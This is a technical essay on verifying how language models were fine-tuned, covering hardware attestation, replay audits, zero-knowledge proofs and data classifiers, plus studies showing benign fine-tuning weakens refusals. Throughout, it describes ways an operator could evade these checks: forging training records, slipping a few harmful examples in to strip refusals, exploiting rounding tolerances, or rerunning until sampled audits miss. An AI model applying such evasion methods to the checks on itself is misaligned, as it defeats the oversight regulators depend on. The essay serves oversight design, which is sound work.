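A certificate for a fine-tune also has to name the starting weights, which the list doesn't mention. An operator that starts from a model whose refusals have already been removed can train only on harmless data and still produce a dangerous checkpoint. The code matters because reversing one sign in it would train the model away from the good answers. The order of the examples matters too. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, cite work by Shumailov and colleagues in which reordering ordinary training data could stop a model from learning, or teach it behaviour that wasn't in the data.

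Tan and colleagues propose signing these claims with the hash of the finished weights, so that nobody can attach the certificate to a different file. But an operator can sign a false claim, so the verifier needs either evidence from hardware that monitored the run or a record detailed enough for someone to repeat parts of the run.

### Letting the hardware sign the run

Most servers now have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on the motherboard, a small chip that the Trusted Computing Group specified for PCs. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a system from the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security that uses the TPM to certify fine-tuning. The TPM records the software that the machine loads, the training procedure, the input data and the finished weights. A verifier who has the data can hash it and check it against the certificate.

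AICert is a proof of concept that works only with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and as of 2024 no third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use it to confirm that a fine-tune introduced no backdoors, but they also list detecting poisoned data as future work. AICert cannot yet rule out backdoors, because the hash of a data file does not show whether the data is poisoned.

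Atlas, the framework by Spoczynski and colleagues, runs the training code inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A small program beside the training job hashes all the job's inputs and outputs, records the settings and the changes to the weights, and signs the result with a key from the TEE. Each signed record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a regulator can trace the model in service back through the customer-support training and the safety training to the original model. If the operator ran an undeclared stage, the chain will have a gap, because the next stage will start from weights that no record accounts for.

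In preliminary tests on small models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues name poor support for attesting GPUs as an obstacle, and large models need many GPUs. The verifier also has to read the training code, as it does with attested serving. If an approved script downloads additional examples during the run, the hardware will sign an accurate certificate that doesn't list them.

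### Keeping a record and replaying parts of it

The other approach needs no special hardware during training. It grew out of disputes over ownership. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way for a developer to show that it had trained a model and not stolen it. As Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains, the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the data and settings for each step. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, repeats the k steps and checks that

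‖W′ − W‖ < ε,

where W is the later checkpoint in the record, W′ is the verifier's own result, and ε allows for rounding differences. A thief who has only the final weights would find it hard to invent a history that passes.

Shavit wanted to use such records to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the operator would have to produce a training record that accounted for each hash. This is harder than proving ownership, because an operator with something to hide can use its knowledge of the true record to write a false one, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on training. Shavit left finding a secure method as an open problem.

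The proposal explicitly leaves out small training runs because they take more inspections to catch. By its own figures, inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year at an operator that owns 100,000 to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's within 30 days. For a fine-tune a thousandth of that size, they would have to inspect every chip about 240 times a year. The regulator can avoid having to find hidden fine-tunes by requiring the serving machines to load only checkpoints that have a certificate, which a hidden fine-tune won't have.

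Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for checks that cost less than replay. They found that a language model remembers a text best just after training on it. They measured this as

M = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on the text in question,

where the loss is low when the model predicts a text well. If the record is honest, M should jump for each batch of data at the checkpoint that follows it. Testing 1% of the data this way, and checking the order of the data, would cost about 1.3% of the computing power of the original run. On GPT-2, the tests exposed records that joined two different runs together, contained invented checkpoints, or listed data that the model had never seen.

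A memory test can't reveal undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. Choi and colleagues use replay to detect such data. When they added 5% of computer code to one of the 18 segments of a run, the replayed weights visibly differed from the recorded ones. But they warn that an operator could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being noticed, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious gap for a regulator concerned with refusals, because *RefusalGuard* showed that ten harmful examples can be enough to weaken them.

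### Why the operator must commit before the run

Replay shows that the recorded data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but other data might do so too. In each training step, the program works out a correction for every example in the batch and applies the average. If the corrections to some weight are 1 and 5 for two examples, the weight moves by 3. Two other examples with corrections of 2 and 4 would move it by the same amount, so an operator who had trained on the first pair could claim to have used the second.

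Thudi and colleagues called this forging. They were studying machine unlearning, in which a company removes one person's data from a model, and concluded that nobody can prove from the weights alone that a model has not used certain data, and that only an auditable process can provide the evidence. They also proved that if two data sets come from the same source, the chance of finding batches with nearly identical effects approaches 1 as the batches grow (summarised in Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*).

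The theorem is less alarming for the regulator than it sounds, because it deals with data of the same kind, such as photos of two different people. An operator who had trained away refusals would have to find customer-support conversations that move billions of weights in the same way as the harmful examples did. Suliman and colleagues also tested known forgeries on four models with up to 5.7 million weights. When they replaced every example in a batch, the forged step missed the recorded weights by at least 10,000 times the rounding error in two common number formats, and by about 100 times in the coarser BF16. A verifier with a sensible tolerance would reject all of these. The risky case was BF16 with one forged example in a batch of 100, where the error was sometimes no larger than rounding error.

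An exact forgery seems harder still. Baluta and colleagues proved that the known attacks cannot produce one. Suliman and colleagues showed that, for simple networks, forging exactly amounts to solving a set of linear equations. There may be infinitely many solutions, but most are not valid data, since a pixel, for example, can't have a brightness of −3.7. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid solution is infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives an upper bound of ε^((d−r)/2) on the share of possible data points that imitate a given update to within ε, where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, making ε ten times smaller makes the bound 10⁵⁰ times smaller. Finding a forgery by chance is therefore practically impossible, but the result doesn't rule out constructing one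 deliberately.

The operator can commit to a training run by publishing a hash of the data, code and settings before training starts. This makes an innocent-looking run much harder to engineer, because the operator can no longer search for an innocent explanation after seeing the finished weights. It would have to write innocent-looking data in advance that steers the model through weights it hasn't computed yet.

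Choi and colleagues strengthen this by making the order of the data depend on the data. The seed that shuffles the examples d₁ to dₙ is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, ∘ joins strings together, and r is a 32-bit number that the operator chooses. If the operator edits one letter in one example, all the examples land in a new order and the model takes a different path. That would spoil any forgery tailored to the old path.

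Choosing r gives the operator some freedom, because a fine-tune takes little enough compute that the operator could try many values in private before committing to one. The regulator could prevent this by choosing r itself after receiving the hashes of the data. The operator could still commit to data that are harmful in any order.

Reinforcement learning, which many fine-tunes use, doesn't fit the scheme because the model generates much of its own training data during the run. The operator could commit to the prompts, the scoring program and the seeds, and record the model's answers as they appear. But Choi and colleagues leave open the problem of how to protect against forged data in this setting.

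### Auditing a fine-tune in blocks

AFTUNE, the auditing system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, applies replay to fine-tuning. It was designed for customers who send data to a cloud provider and want to know that the provider used the data as agreed, without seeing the provider's secret model.

Replaying even one step of a large model takes more memory than a TEE on an ordinary processor usually has. AFTUNE therefore divides the run along two dimensions. It might group the model's layers in fours and the training steps in eights, so that each block covers four layers over eight steps. In every step, numbers flow forwards through the layers to produce an answer, and corrections then flow backwards. The provider saves only the numbers that cross the edges of a block, along with the block's weights at its start and end. It hashes them straight away and sends the hashes to the customer. The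 audit then has four steps:

1. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random.
2. The provider loads the saved numbers for those blocks into a TEE.
3. The TEE hashes them and compares the results with the hashes the customer already has.
4. It recomputes each block and checks that the outcome agrees with the record, within a tolerance.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so any number the provider falsifies at a boundary has to pass the checks on both blocks. The TEE holds at most one block at a time and reports only the verdict to the customer.

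The costs for two language models depended on the size of the blocks:

| | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Added training time | 11–28% | 18–36% |
| Storage per 2,048 examples | 179–304 GB | 131–201 GB |
| Time to check one block | 30–122 seconds | 21–76 seconds |

Larger blocks reduced the added training time and storage but took longer to check. With medium-sized blocks, a customer-support job with 30,000 examples on the Llama model would need about two terabytes of storage until the audit was over.

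AFTUNE's customer chose the training data and has a copy, so any example that the provider adds or swaps will cause a mismatch. The regulator, however, is dealing with an operator who both chooses the data and runs the training. This operator could include harmful examples in the declared data, train on them, and pass every audit, because AFTUNE checks whether the training run matches its declaration.

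The regulator therefore has to make up for not knowing what the customer already knows. It needs the operator to commit to the data before the run, and somebody has to examine what the data contain. Whether anyone can examine secret data, and how well the data predict the model's behaviour, are separate problems. The audit still has a purpose, because examining the declared data is pointless if the operator trained on something else.

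### How many blocks to check

Suppose the verifier replays each block with probability p, and the operator has tampered with k of them. Each tampered block escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Tampered blocks | 1% checked | 10% checked | 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
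| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking a small sample of training steps works well against an operator who cheats throughout a run, for example by skipping half the training to save money, but badly against one who needs to change very little. Removing refusals is such a case, since ten harmful examples fit easily into one batch. If all ten went into a single step, a verifier who checked 1% of the steps would have a 99% chance of missing them, and would have to check 95% of the steps for a 95% chance of catching them.

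A verifier can detect undeclared training examples more often by choosing which blocks to check than by checking at random. In each step, these examples have to enter the model through its first layers, so a verifier looking for them needs to check only the blocks that read the data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* considers a provider who replaces 10% of the examples in a Llama fine-tune. Checking 20% of all blocks at random would detect this 35.9% of the time. Half as many checks, all on blocks that read the data, would detect it 97.8% of the time. But a provider who knew that the verifier favored these blocks could tamper with the weights in later layers instead, so the verifier should keep its choice secret until the provider has handed over every hash.

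For a fine-tune, the verifier may be able to check every block. If a run has 140 blocks and each takes 48 seconds, a complete audit takes about two hours on one machine, and several machines can divide the work. The detection rate then no longer depends on k, though deviations within the tolerance can still go undetected.

### Checking steps while the run is under way

AFTUNE's records take up a lot of space because the customer may ask for any block later. Liu and Sharma (*Training Witnesses*, 2026) avoid this by deciding immediately after each step whether to check it. They wanted researchers to be able to prove how a model was trained, so that others could trust a published result without repeating an expensive run.

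A separate program runs alongside the training and records each step. The record contains short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state (running averages that influence the next step) before and after the step, and hashes of the batch. The program computes a random-looking number from this record and the previous one, and uses it to decide whether to check the step. The trainer can't know whether a step will be checked until it has committed to that step. To check a step, the program restores the earlier state, repeats the step with the declared data and compares the results. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, and the program signs each record with a fresh key, which it then discards. Rewriting an earlier record would break the chain of hashes.

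Hashing all the weights after every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma first shrink them. They multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix, which replaces each row of weights with a few weighted sums, and hash only the sums. Changing one weight in a row changes its sums. With 41 sums per row, someone would have to alter at least 42 weights in a row to keep all its sums the same, and spot checks on individual weights are more likely to catch widespread changes. Liu and Sharma also tried training a model to evade the check, but every altered model they tested still failed it.

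They tested the system on models with 100 million to two billion weights. With checks on 1% of the steps, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The checks almost always caught added, omitted and substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Replay exposes added data because the declared batch alone doesn't produce the recorded weights.

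Those tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch with light sampling. If the verifier checks 1% of steps, the chance of detection reaches 99% only when the operator tampers with about 460 steps, and many fine-tunes have fewer steps than that. Liu and Sharma also consider a trainer who repeats the whole run until the checks happen to miss every bad step. They estimate that this would take 100 attempts on average at a 1% checking rate, which is true for about 460 bad steps, but a run with only one bad step would escape on 99% of attempts. Their formal protocol allows only one attempt per random number the verifier issues and counts an abandoned run as a failure. A regulator should insist on that rule and, for short runs, on a much higher checking rate.

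A verifier can also use the records to search the training data for a particular passage, because the program hashes every stretch of text of a certain length. A regulator could search for published collections of harmful examples this way. Like a list of bad model hashes, this search finds only exact copies.

Verification depends on the program that writes the records and carries out the checks, and this program runs on the trainer's own machine. The security proof assumes that a cryptographic method protects the program. The working version uses obfuscation instead because it is faster, scrambling the code so that the trainer can't easily read or change it. Liu and Sharma state that they assume the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour. That may be reasonable for researchers who want a place on a leaderboard, but an operator with a large budget has more reason to try, so a regulator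 would do better to run the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

For a certificate about safeguards, the regulator would also need someone it trusts to read the training code. Liu and Sharma let the trainer keep this code secret, as long as every step uses the same code. They limit its length so that nobody can hide training data in it, but a short program can still train a model to stop refusing.

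### Rounding errors and the room they leave

An honest replay of a training run often gives slightly different weights because of rounding. Suliman and colleagues repeated each step of their small models' training ten times and measured the distance between the original and repeated weights. With 32-bit numbers, the distance was never more than about 0.000001, but with the 16-bit format BF16 it reached 0.0006. Repeating the steps on a different type of GPU typically made the distance about ten times larger.

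A verifier that sets the tolerance from tests on its own machines can therefore accuse an honest operator of cheating. In one of their examples, a verifier with a recent gaming GPU sees errors of 10⁻⁸ and sets its tolerance there. The operator trained on an older data-centre GPU, and its honest record has errors of up to 10⁻⁶. A tolerance wide enough for every kind of hardware would avoid the false accusation but make cheating easier. This is why the certificate should name the accelerator and its drivers.

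How much that room helps a cheat depends on what small changes can achieve. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that planting a backdoor by altering the weights took changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in a BF16 replay. BF16 was too coarse for checking a model's answers, though, because harmful changes could go undetected among the rounding errors, so the system needs 32-bit numbers for those checks.

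The result for training is encouraging, but the tolerance applies to each block of steps separately, so small deviations can add up. Suppose a run has 1,000 blocks, and the operator shifts the weights by the full tolerance τ in the same direction in each. The total shift is 1,000τ. Rounding errors in an honest run point in random directions and mostly cancel, so even if each were as large as τ, their total would be only about √1,000 × τ, or 32τ. A verifier that checks each block alone would pass both runs, so it should also compare the deviations across blocks and become suspicious if they point in the same direction.

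Removing the rounding differences altogether is better. Suliman and colleagues found that they vanished when the training was repeated on the same type of GPU with the software's deterministic setting on. The setting slows training and didn't help across different types of GPU, where errors of about 10⁻⁶ remained. Baluta and colleagues propose that verifiers accept no error. Suliman and colleagues consider that unrealistic as a general rule, because the original hardware may not be available. A regulator that sets the conditions before the run can make it realistic by requiring deterministic software and a type of GPU that the regulator also has.

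Under those conditions, the simplest way to audit a fine-tune is to repeat all of it. The regulator starts from the approved weights, runs the declared code on the committed data, and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the model in service. If the hashes match, the declared inputs produce the weights in use, so it doesn't matter what else the operator did. In the AFTUNE tests, ordinary training of the Llama model took 63 seconds for 2,048 examples, so one pass through 30,000 examples would take about 15 minutes. If the regulator can get access to the weights and the data, repeating 120,000 such jobs a year would take about four machines of that kind running continuously.

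## Can the run be checked if the data and the model stay secret?

Many operators won't give a regulator that access. The weights are a trade secret, and the training data may be conversations with a client's customers, which privacy law can forbid the operator from sharing. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan gives the example of health data, which one regulation protects while another demands evidence about it. The operator can still publish a hash of the data before the run and later prove that it trained on data matching that hash.

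The regulator learns as little about the data from a hash of the data as it learned about the model from a weight hash. Suppose one file holds 30,000 customer-support conversations and another holds the same conversations plus ten harmful examples. The two files have unrelated hashes, and the regulator cannot tell from them which file contains the harmful examples. Even a perfect run certificate would therefore leave the regulator with the same problem, now about the data instead of the weights.

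Data are easier to examine than weights because people can read them. The operator can also hash the data in a Merkle tree, which lets it reveal single examples later. It hashes each example, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. For 30,000 examples, this takes 15 rounds of pairing. To prove that a conversation belongs to the data set, the operator shows the regulator the conversation and 15 other hashes from the tree, and the regulator checks that they produce the same root. Each proof reveals the conversation, so reviewing all 30,000 this way would reveal the whole data set.

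*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that a model came from the declared inputs and checking that those inputs have the required properties. Its goal is to do both without exposing models, data or code. Cryptography and protected hardware offer different ways to do this.

### Proving a training step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof could convince the regulator that the operator knows starting weights, data and new weights that match the three hashes, and that the agreed training code produces the new weights from the starting weights and data.

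*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a proof for adapter training. The system, since renamed VeriLoRA, turns matrix multiplications into polynomials and checks them at random points, much like the rank proof of Shang and colleagues. For operations that aren't sums or products, such as exponentials, the operator proves that its secret values appear in public tables of 65,536 entries each.

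The largest model tested was OPT-13B, which has 13 billion weights. On one A100 GPU, proving one training step on one example took 249 seconds. Making the commitments that the proof relies on took another 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds.

Proving 1,000 such steps one after another would take about 2.9 days, or 9.3 days if the operator had to redo all the commitments each time. The regulator could check the proofs in about an hour. But those steps cover only 1,000 examples, and at the slower rate a job with 30,000 would need about 280 days of GPU time, which costs around $13,000 at $2 an hour. Several GPUs could share the work, and larger batches might cost less per example, although Liao and colleagues didn't measure them. A hospital might pay that much for one sensitive model, but proving 120,000 jobs a year would cost about $1.6 billion.

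The proof also covers slightly different arithmetic from what a GPU normally does. Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers, so Liao and colleagues convert the model's numbers first. Because of rounding, ordinary training on the same data would give slightly different weights and an unrelated hash, so the operator would have to serve the weights from the whole-number computation.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) skips the training steps and proves only an outcome. The operator commits to its secret weights and proves their value on a stated objective, such as the average prediction error on a public set of texts. A regulator could use this as a test result but would learn nothing about the training data.

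### A design for whole training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to cover the training of the largest models at a small extra cost. The developer would train in the GPU's usual number format, keep hashed records, and prove only the parts that an auditor picks at random:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that binds it to a training specification, the starting weights, the data and any claims it makes about the run.
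2. Only then does the auditor pick random examples from the committed data. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
3. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results from every step, and a device that the auditor trusts hashes the traffic between the machines. Without the device, the developer could invent consistent records of a computation that never took place.
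4. The auditor challenges random steps. The developer repeats each one on its GPUs and proves that the numbers match the published hashes and the declared operations.
5. Each of these proofs also updates the claims. If the developer promised to stay below a certain amount of computation, the proof adds the step's share to a running total and checks that the total is still below the limit.

Sampling within each step reduces the computation needed for a proof. To check a matrix multiplication, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries of the result. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. For a model with 405 billion weights, sampling cuts the work of proving one step by a factor of roughly 100,000, to an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. The auditor would request only a few full-step proofs and many smaller ones. A single bad step would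 usually go undetected, as it would with replay.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. They cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that a conventional proof would multiply the cost by about 500,000. Most of the 2 to 10% comes from making the GPUs' arithmetic repeatable, which they measured at 1.6 to 8.2% on a model with seven billion weights. The rest is mostly projection. They expect a proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out the corrections to the weights. Nobody has proved it for a full language model in the GPU's own number format, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

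These projections are for dense pre-training, the long first stage of training for a model that uses all its weights on every token. They don't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights on each token, as many of the largest models do.

Fine-tuning on fixed examples uses the same kind of training step as pre-training, so parts of the method should carry over. But a small fine-tune fits on one server, and the auditor's device monitors only traffic between servers, so it would miss the run. The operator could make up for this by proving every step of the short run, which would account for every change between the approved weights and the served ones.

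### Proving what the data contain

The proposal's data-content claim would most interest a regulator worried about refusals. Before training, the developer promises that a public classifier, a program that labels each text as harmful or harmless, will flag less than a set share of the data. To support this, the developer proves that randomly chosen examples belong to the committed data set, runs the classifier on them inside the proof, and shows that the flagged share is low enough. The regulator doesn't see any of the examples.

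Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues extend the result from the sample to the whole data set with Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − δ,

flagged share of all data ≤ flagged share of sample + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples in the sample. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 3.9 percentage points. Getting it down to one point takes about 15,000 examples. The inequality is loose when flags are rare, and an exact calculation does better: if the classifier flags none of 1,000 examples, the regulator can be 95% confident that it would flag less than 0.3% of the whole set.

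For a job with 30,000 examples, the operator could remove the sampling error by running the classifier on all of them. A percentage limit might still allow ten harmful examples, since they make up only 0.03% of the data.

Claims about data are harder to enforce than claims about computation. A developer that trains a larger model than it declared will produce matrices of the wrong shape and different network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think an auditor could catch this for $15,000 to $25,000, even in a $100 million run. Harmful text in the committed data leaves no such traces. They expect data checks to need closer to 500 full-step challenges, which would cost about $7 million for a run of that size.

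*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which works even if a regulator doesn't want to name its classifier in advance. The operator first commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request any function of the committed data and weights and get the result with a proof. Because the operator commits before it sees the classifier, it can't choose its data to suit that classifier.

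*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) sets quotas instead of running a classifier. The hash of each example also covers details such as its source and licence, and the operator proves that no category exceeds its quota in any pass through the data. Quotas would help enforce a rule about the mix of languages, for instance. They are weak against harmful content unless someone checks the labels, because a harmful example labelled "customer support" counts towards that category's quota.

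### A reviewer inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can also examine secret data and release only a verdict. Laminator, the system by Duddu and colleagues that signs a model's accuracy, can sign properties of a data set too, such as the proportion of women in it. One signed statement covers the data and another covers the training:

Sign(Hash(data), result)

Sign(Hash(data), Hash(settings), Hash(architecture), Hash(model)).

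Both contain the same data hash, so a verifier can connect the result to the model. For the regulator, the result would be the number of examples that an agreed classifier flagged. A program can't work out every property from the data, and Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certifiers for facts such as where the data came from.

With language models, the connection between the two statements can break. A reviewer reads text, but training uses a converted file in which numbers stand for pieces of words, and that file has a different hash. *PAL*M* adds a signed statement that the second file came from the first. It also deals with data sets that are too large for protected memory. These stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could swap an example after the hardware has hashed the file. PAL*M therefore hashes each example when training reads it, and combines the results as

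h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) (mod q),

where dᵢ is the example in position i and q is a large prime. The product is the same in any order, so it works when training draws the examples at random. The verifier has to rely on the attested program and its seed for the order in which training used them.

PAL*M has run complete fine-tunes, including one that trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 examples in four and a half hours on a protected H100. Hashing and signing added 0.2% to the time when the data were in memory and 1.4% when they were on disk, compared with the same protected hardware without these steps. At the speed Liao and colleagues measured on their larger model, proving the same number of examples would take one GPU about 480 days.

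The reviewer could be a language model. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that two parties who don't trust each other should agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private user data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database but can answer only "YES" or "NO". A similar reviewer could read the customer-support conversations and report whether any would teach a model to comply with dangerous requests.

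Limiting the output to yes or no protects the operator, because each answer reveals at most one bit. A regulator that could ask 1,000 different questions about the same data might learn 1,000 bits, so the operator will want to cap the number of questions. The reviewer must also erase all data from each job before it starts the next. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the H100's protected mode doesn't ensure this, and whoever runs the reviewer may have to switch the machine off and on between jobs.

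Baker and colleagues describe an alternative that relies less on the chip's own security features, in which both sides physically secure a small cluster of machines. They intend it for overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they list building such clusters as future work. Fine-tunes would suit this approach well because they are much smaller. If about four machines can repeat 120,000 jobs a year, a modest facility could rerun every job, have a reviewer read all the data, and then erase everything except the verdict.

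### What each side has to trust

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Protected hardware | Jointly secured facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator trusts | The mathematics and a public checking program | The chip maker and the attested code | Its own inspection of the machines and code |
| The operator trusts | The mathematics | The chip and code, if the machine is outside its control | The guards, the code and the erasure of its data |
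| Can the regulator hide its classifier from the operator? | Only until the operator has to make the proof | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrated so far | Single adapter steps on models of up to 13 billion weights | Complete adapter training on a model with eight billion weights | Not yet built |

PAL*M's security analysis leaves out physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing. This is a serious omission if the machine is in the operator's own building, because the operator is the one with a reason to attack it. Running the job in an independent data centre would help, but the operator would then have to trust that centre's hardware with the model's weights.

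Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make the chips, so rival states may refuse to rely on them. A national regulator that oversees a company has less reason to worry, since the company probably can't influence the chip maker. Their own design also relies on some trusted hardware, because it needs the device on the network.

### How good is the classifier?

With any of these methods, the regulator gets a statement that a particular classifier flagged a certain number of examples in a dataset with a particular hash. The proof or signature guarantees that the count is correct. If the classifier doesn't recognise some kind of harmful example, the regulator will receive a valid certificate even for data full of them.

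The time needed to prove a classifier's work affects how good the classifier can be. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed one text correctly. At that upper limit, reviewing 30,000 conversations would take about 310 days of GPU time. Liao and colleagues cite a proof for GPT-2 that takes under 25 seconds, which would bring the total below nine days. But GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards. Protected hardware can run a strong classifier at close to normal speed. For examining data, this is a better reason to use protected hardware than the savings on the training proof.

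A public classifier also lets the operator test its data in private and submit only what passes. Shumailov and colleagues note that open models are easier to fool with constructed inputs, although outsiders can fully check the reviewing system only if its model and code are open. The regulator could wait until the operator has committed to its data before naming the classifier, or keep the classifier encrypted inside the hardware. If the classifier is encrypted, the operator needs some assurance that it only classifies, which the limit on outputs provides.

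The check also needs a way to handle false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000 will flag about 30 conversations in an honest job of 30,000, so a rule that rejects any job with a flagged conversation would reject nearly every honest operator. The operator could instead show a human reviewer only the flagged conversations, using the Merkle tree to prove that they come from the committed data. The reviewer could then see whether the alarms were justified, and reading 30 conversations intrudes much less than reading all 30,000.

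Before relying on any classifier, the regulator should test it on a mix of ordinary data sets and ones known to have removed safeguards. Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini-1.5-Flash as a checker on a puzzle with known answers, asking it whether a colouring of a network gave neighbouring points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time, though it wrote correct code for the same check more often than that. Current models are far more capable, but an attestation would have certified that model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

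## If the data, code and settings are known, is the model's behaviour known?

Suppose the regulator has accurate records of every training example, the code and the settings, and doesn't have to rely on an unreliable classifier. Anyone who repeats the run gets the same weights, and the weights determine how the model responds. But the records only show how to make the model, so to approve the fine-tune without testing it, the regulator would have to read 30,000 customer-support conversations and work out whether a model trained on them will still refuse to help with a weapon.

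A regulator who finds no harmful examples in the training data cannot be sure that the model's refusals are intact, because training can affect subjects the data doesn't cover. Experiments since 2023 suggest that refusals often do survive such training, but nobody can yet reliably predict when they won't.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on popular public data sets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score, before and after one pass through the data.

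| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The settings also mattered, with larger training steps and smaller batches generally doing more damage. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training them to be helpful works against refusing.

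Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much such results vary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, with no safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Every combination of model and dataset complied with substantially more of the 440 unsafe test requests than the original model did, but the size of the increase varied. The largest difference between seeds was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, which complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap probably comes from randomness in the answers themselves. A certificate would record the seed, but nobody can tell from a seed whether it will produce the safer or the less safe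 model.

The researchers also kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones written by the original Llama model. Training on these did much less damage, and one pass through the Dolly version even made the model safer. The damage therefore seems to come from something new in the content or format of the answers, not from the process of fine-tuning itself. A reviewer looking for harmful text would have approved both versions of the data.

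Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same data instead made the model comply less often. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning. If so, the customer's data and settings only partly determined the model's behaviour.

A follow-up from the same institute, Canada's National Research Council, had more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier studies had chosen their training settings arbitrarily. They tried several settings and kept the checkpoint that performed best on its new task, as a customer probably would. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 1,840 unsafe requests, as classified by the model Llama Guard.

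| Model | Before | After school mathematics | After science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Training on the same mathematics problems made one model slightly less safe and another much safer. The result also depended on which unsafe requests were used in the test. After the mathematics training, the larger Llama model ended well below its starting level on one set of requests and above it on another. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

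*RefusalGuard*, by contrast, reports that Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after training on the same collection of mathematics problems. Both results may be right, since the training settings and tests differed. But a regulator who knew only that an operator had trained this model on school mathematics could not reliably predict the effect on its safety.

One possible explanation is that refusing is partly separate from recognising harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns this recognition into a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly found that, after fine-tuning, models that process sound still detected harmful requests but refused fewer of them. If this is right, training can weaken refusals without teaching the model anything about harmful subjects.

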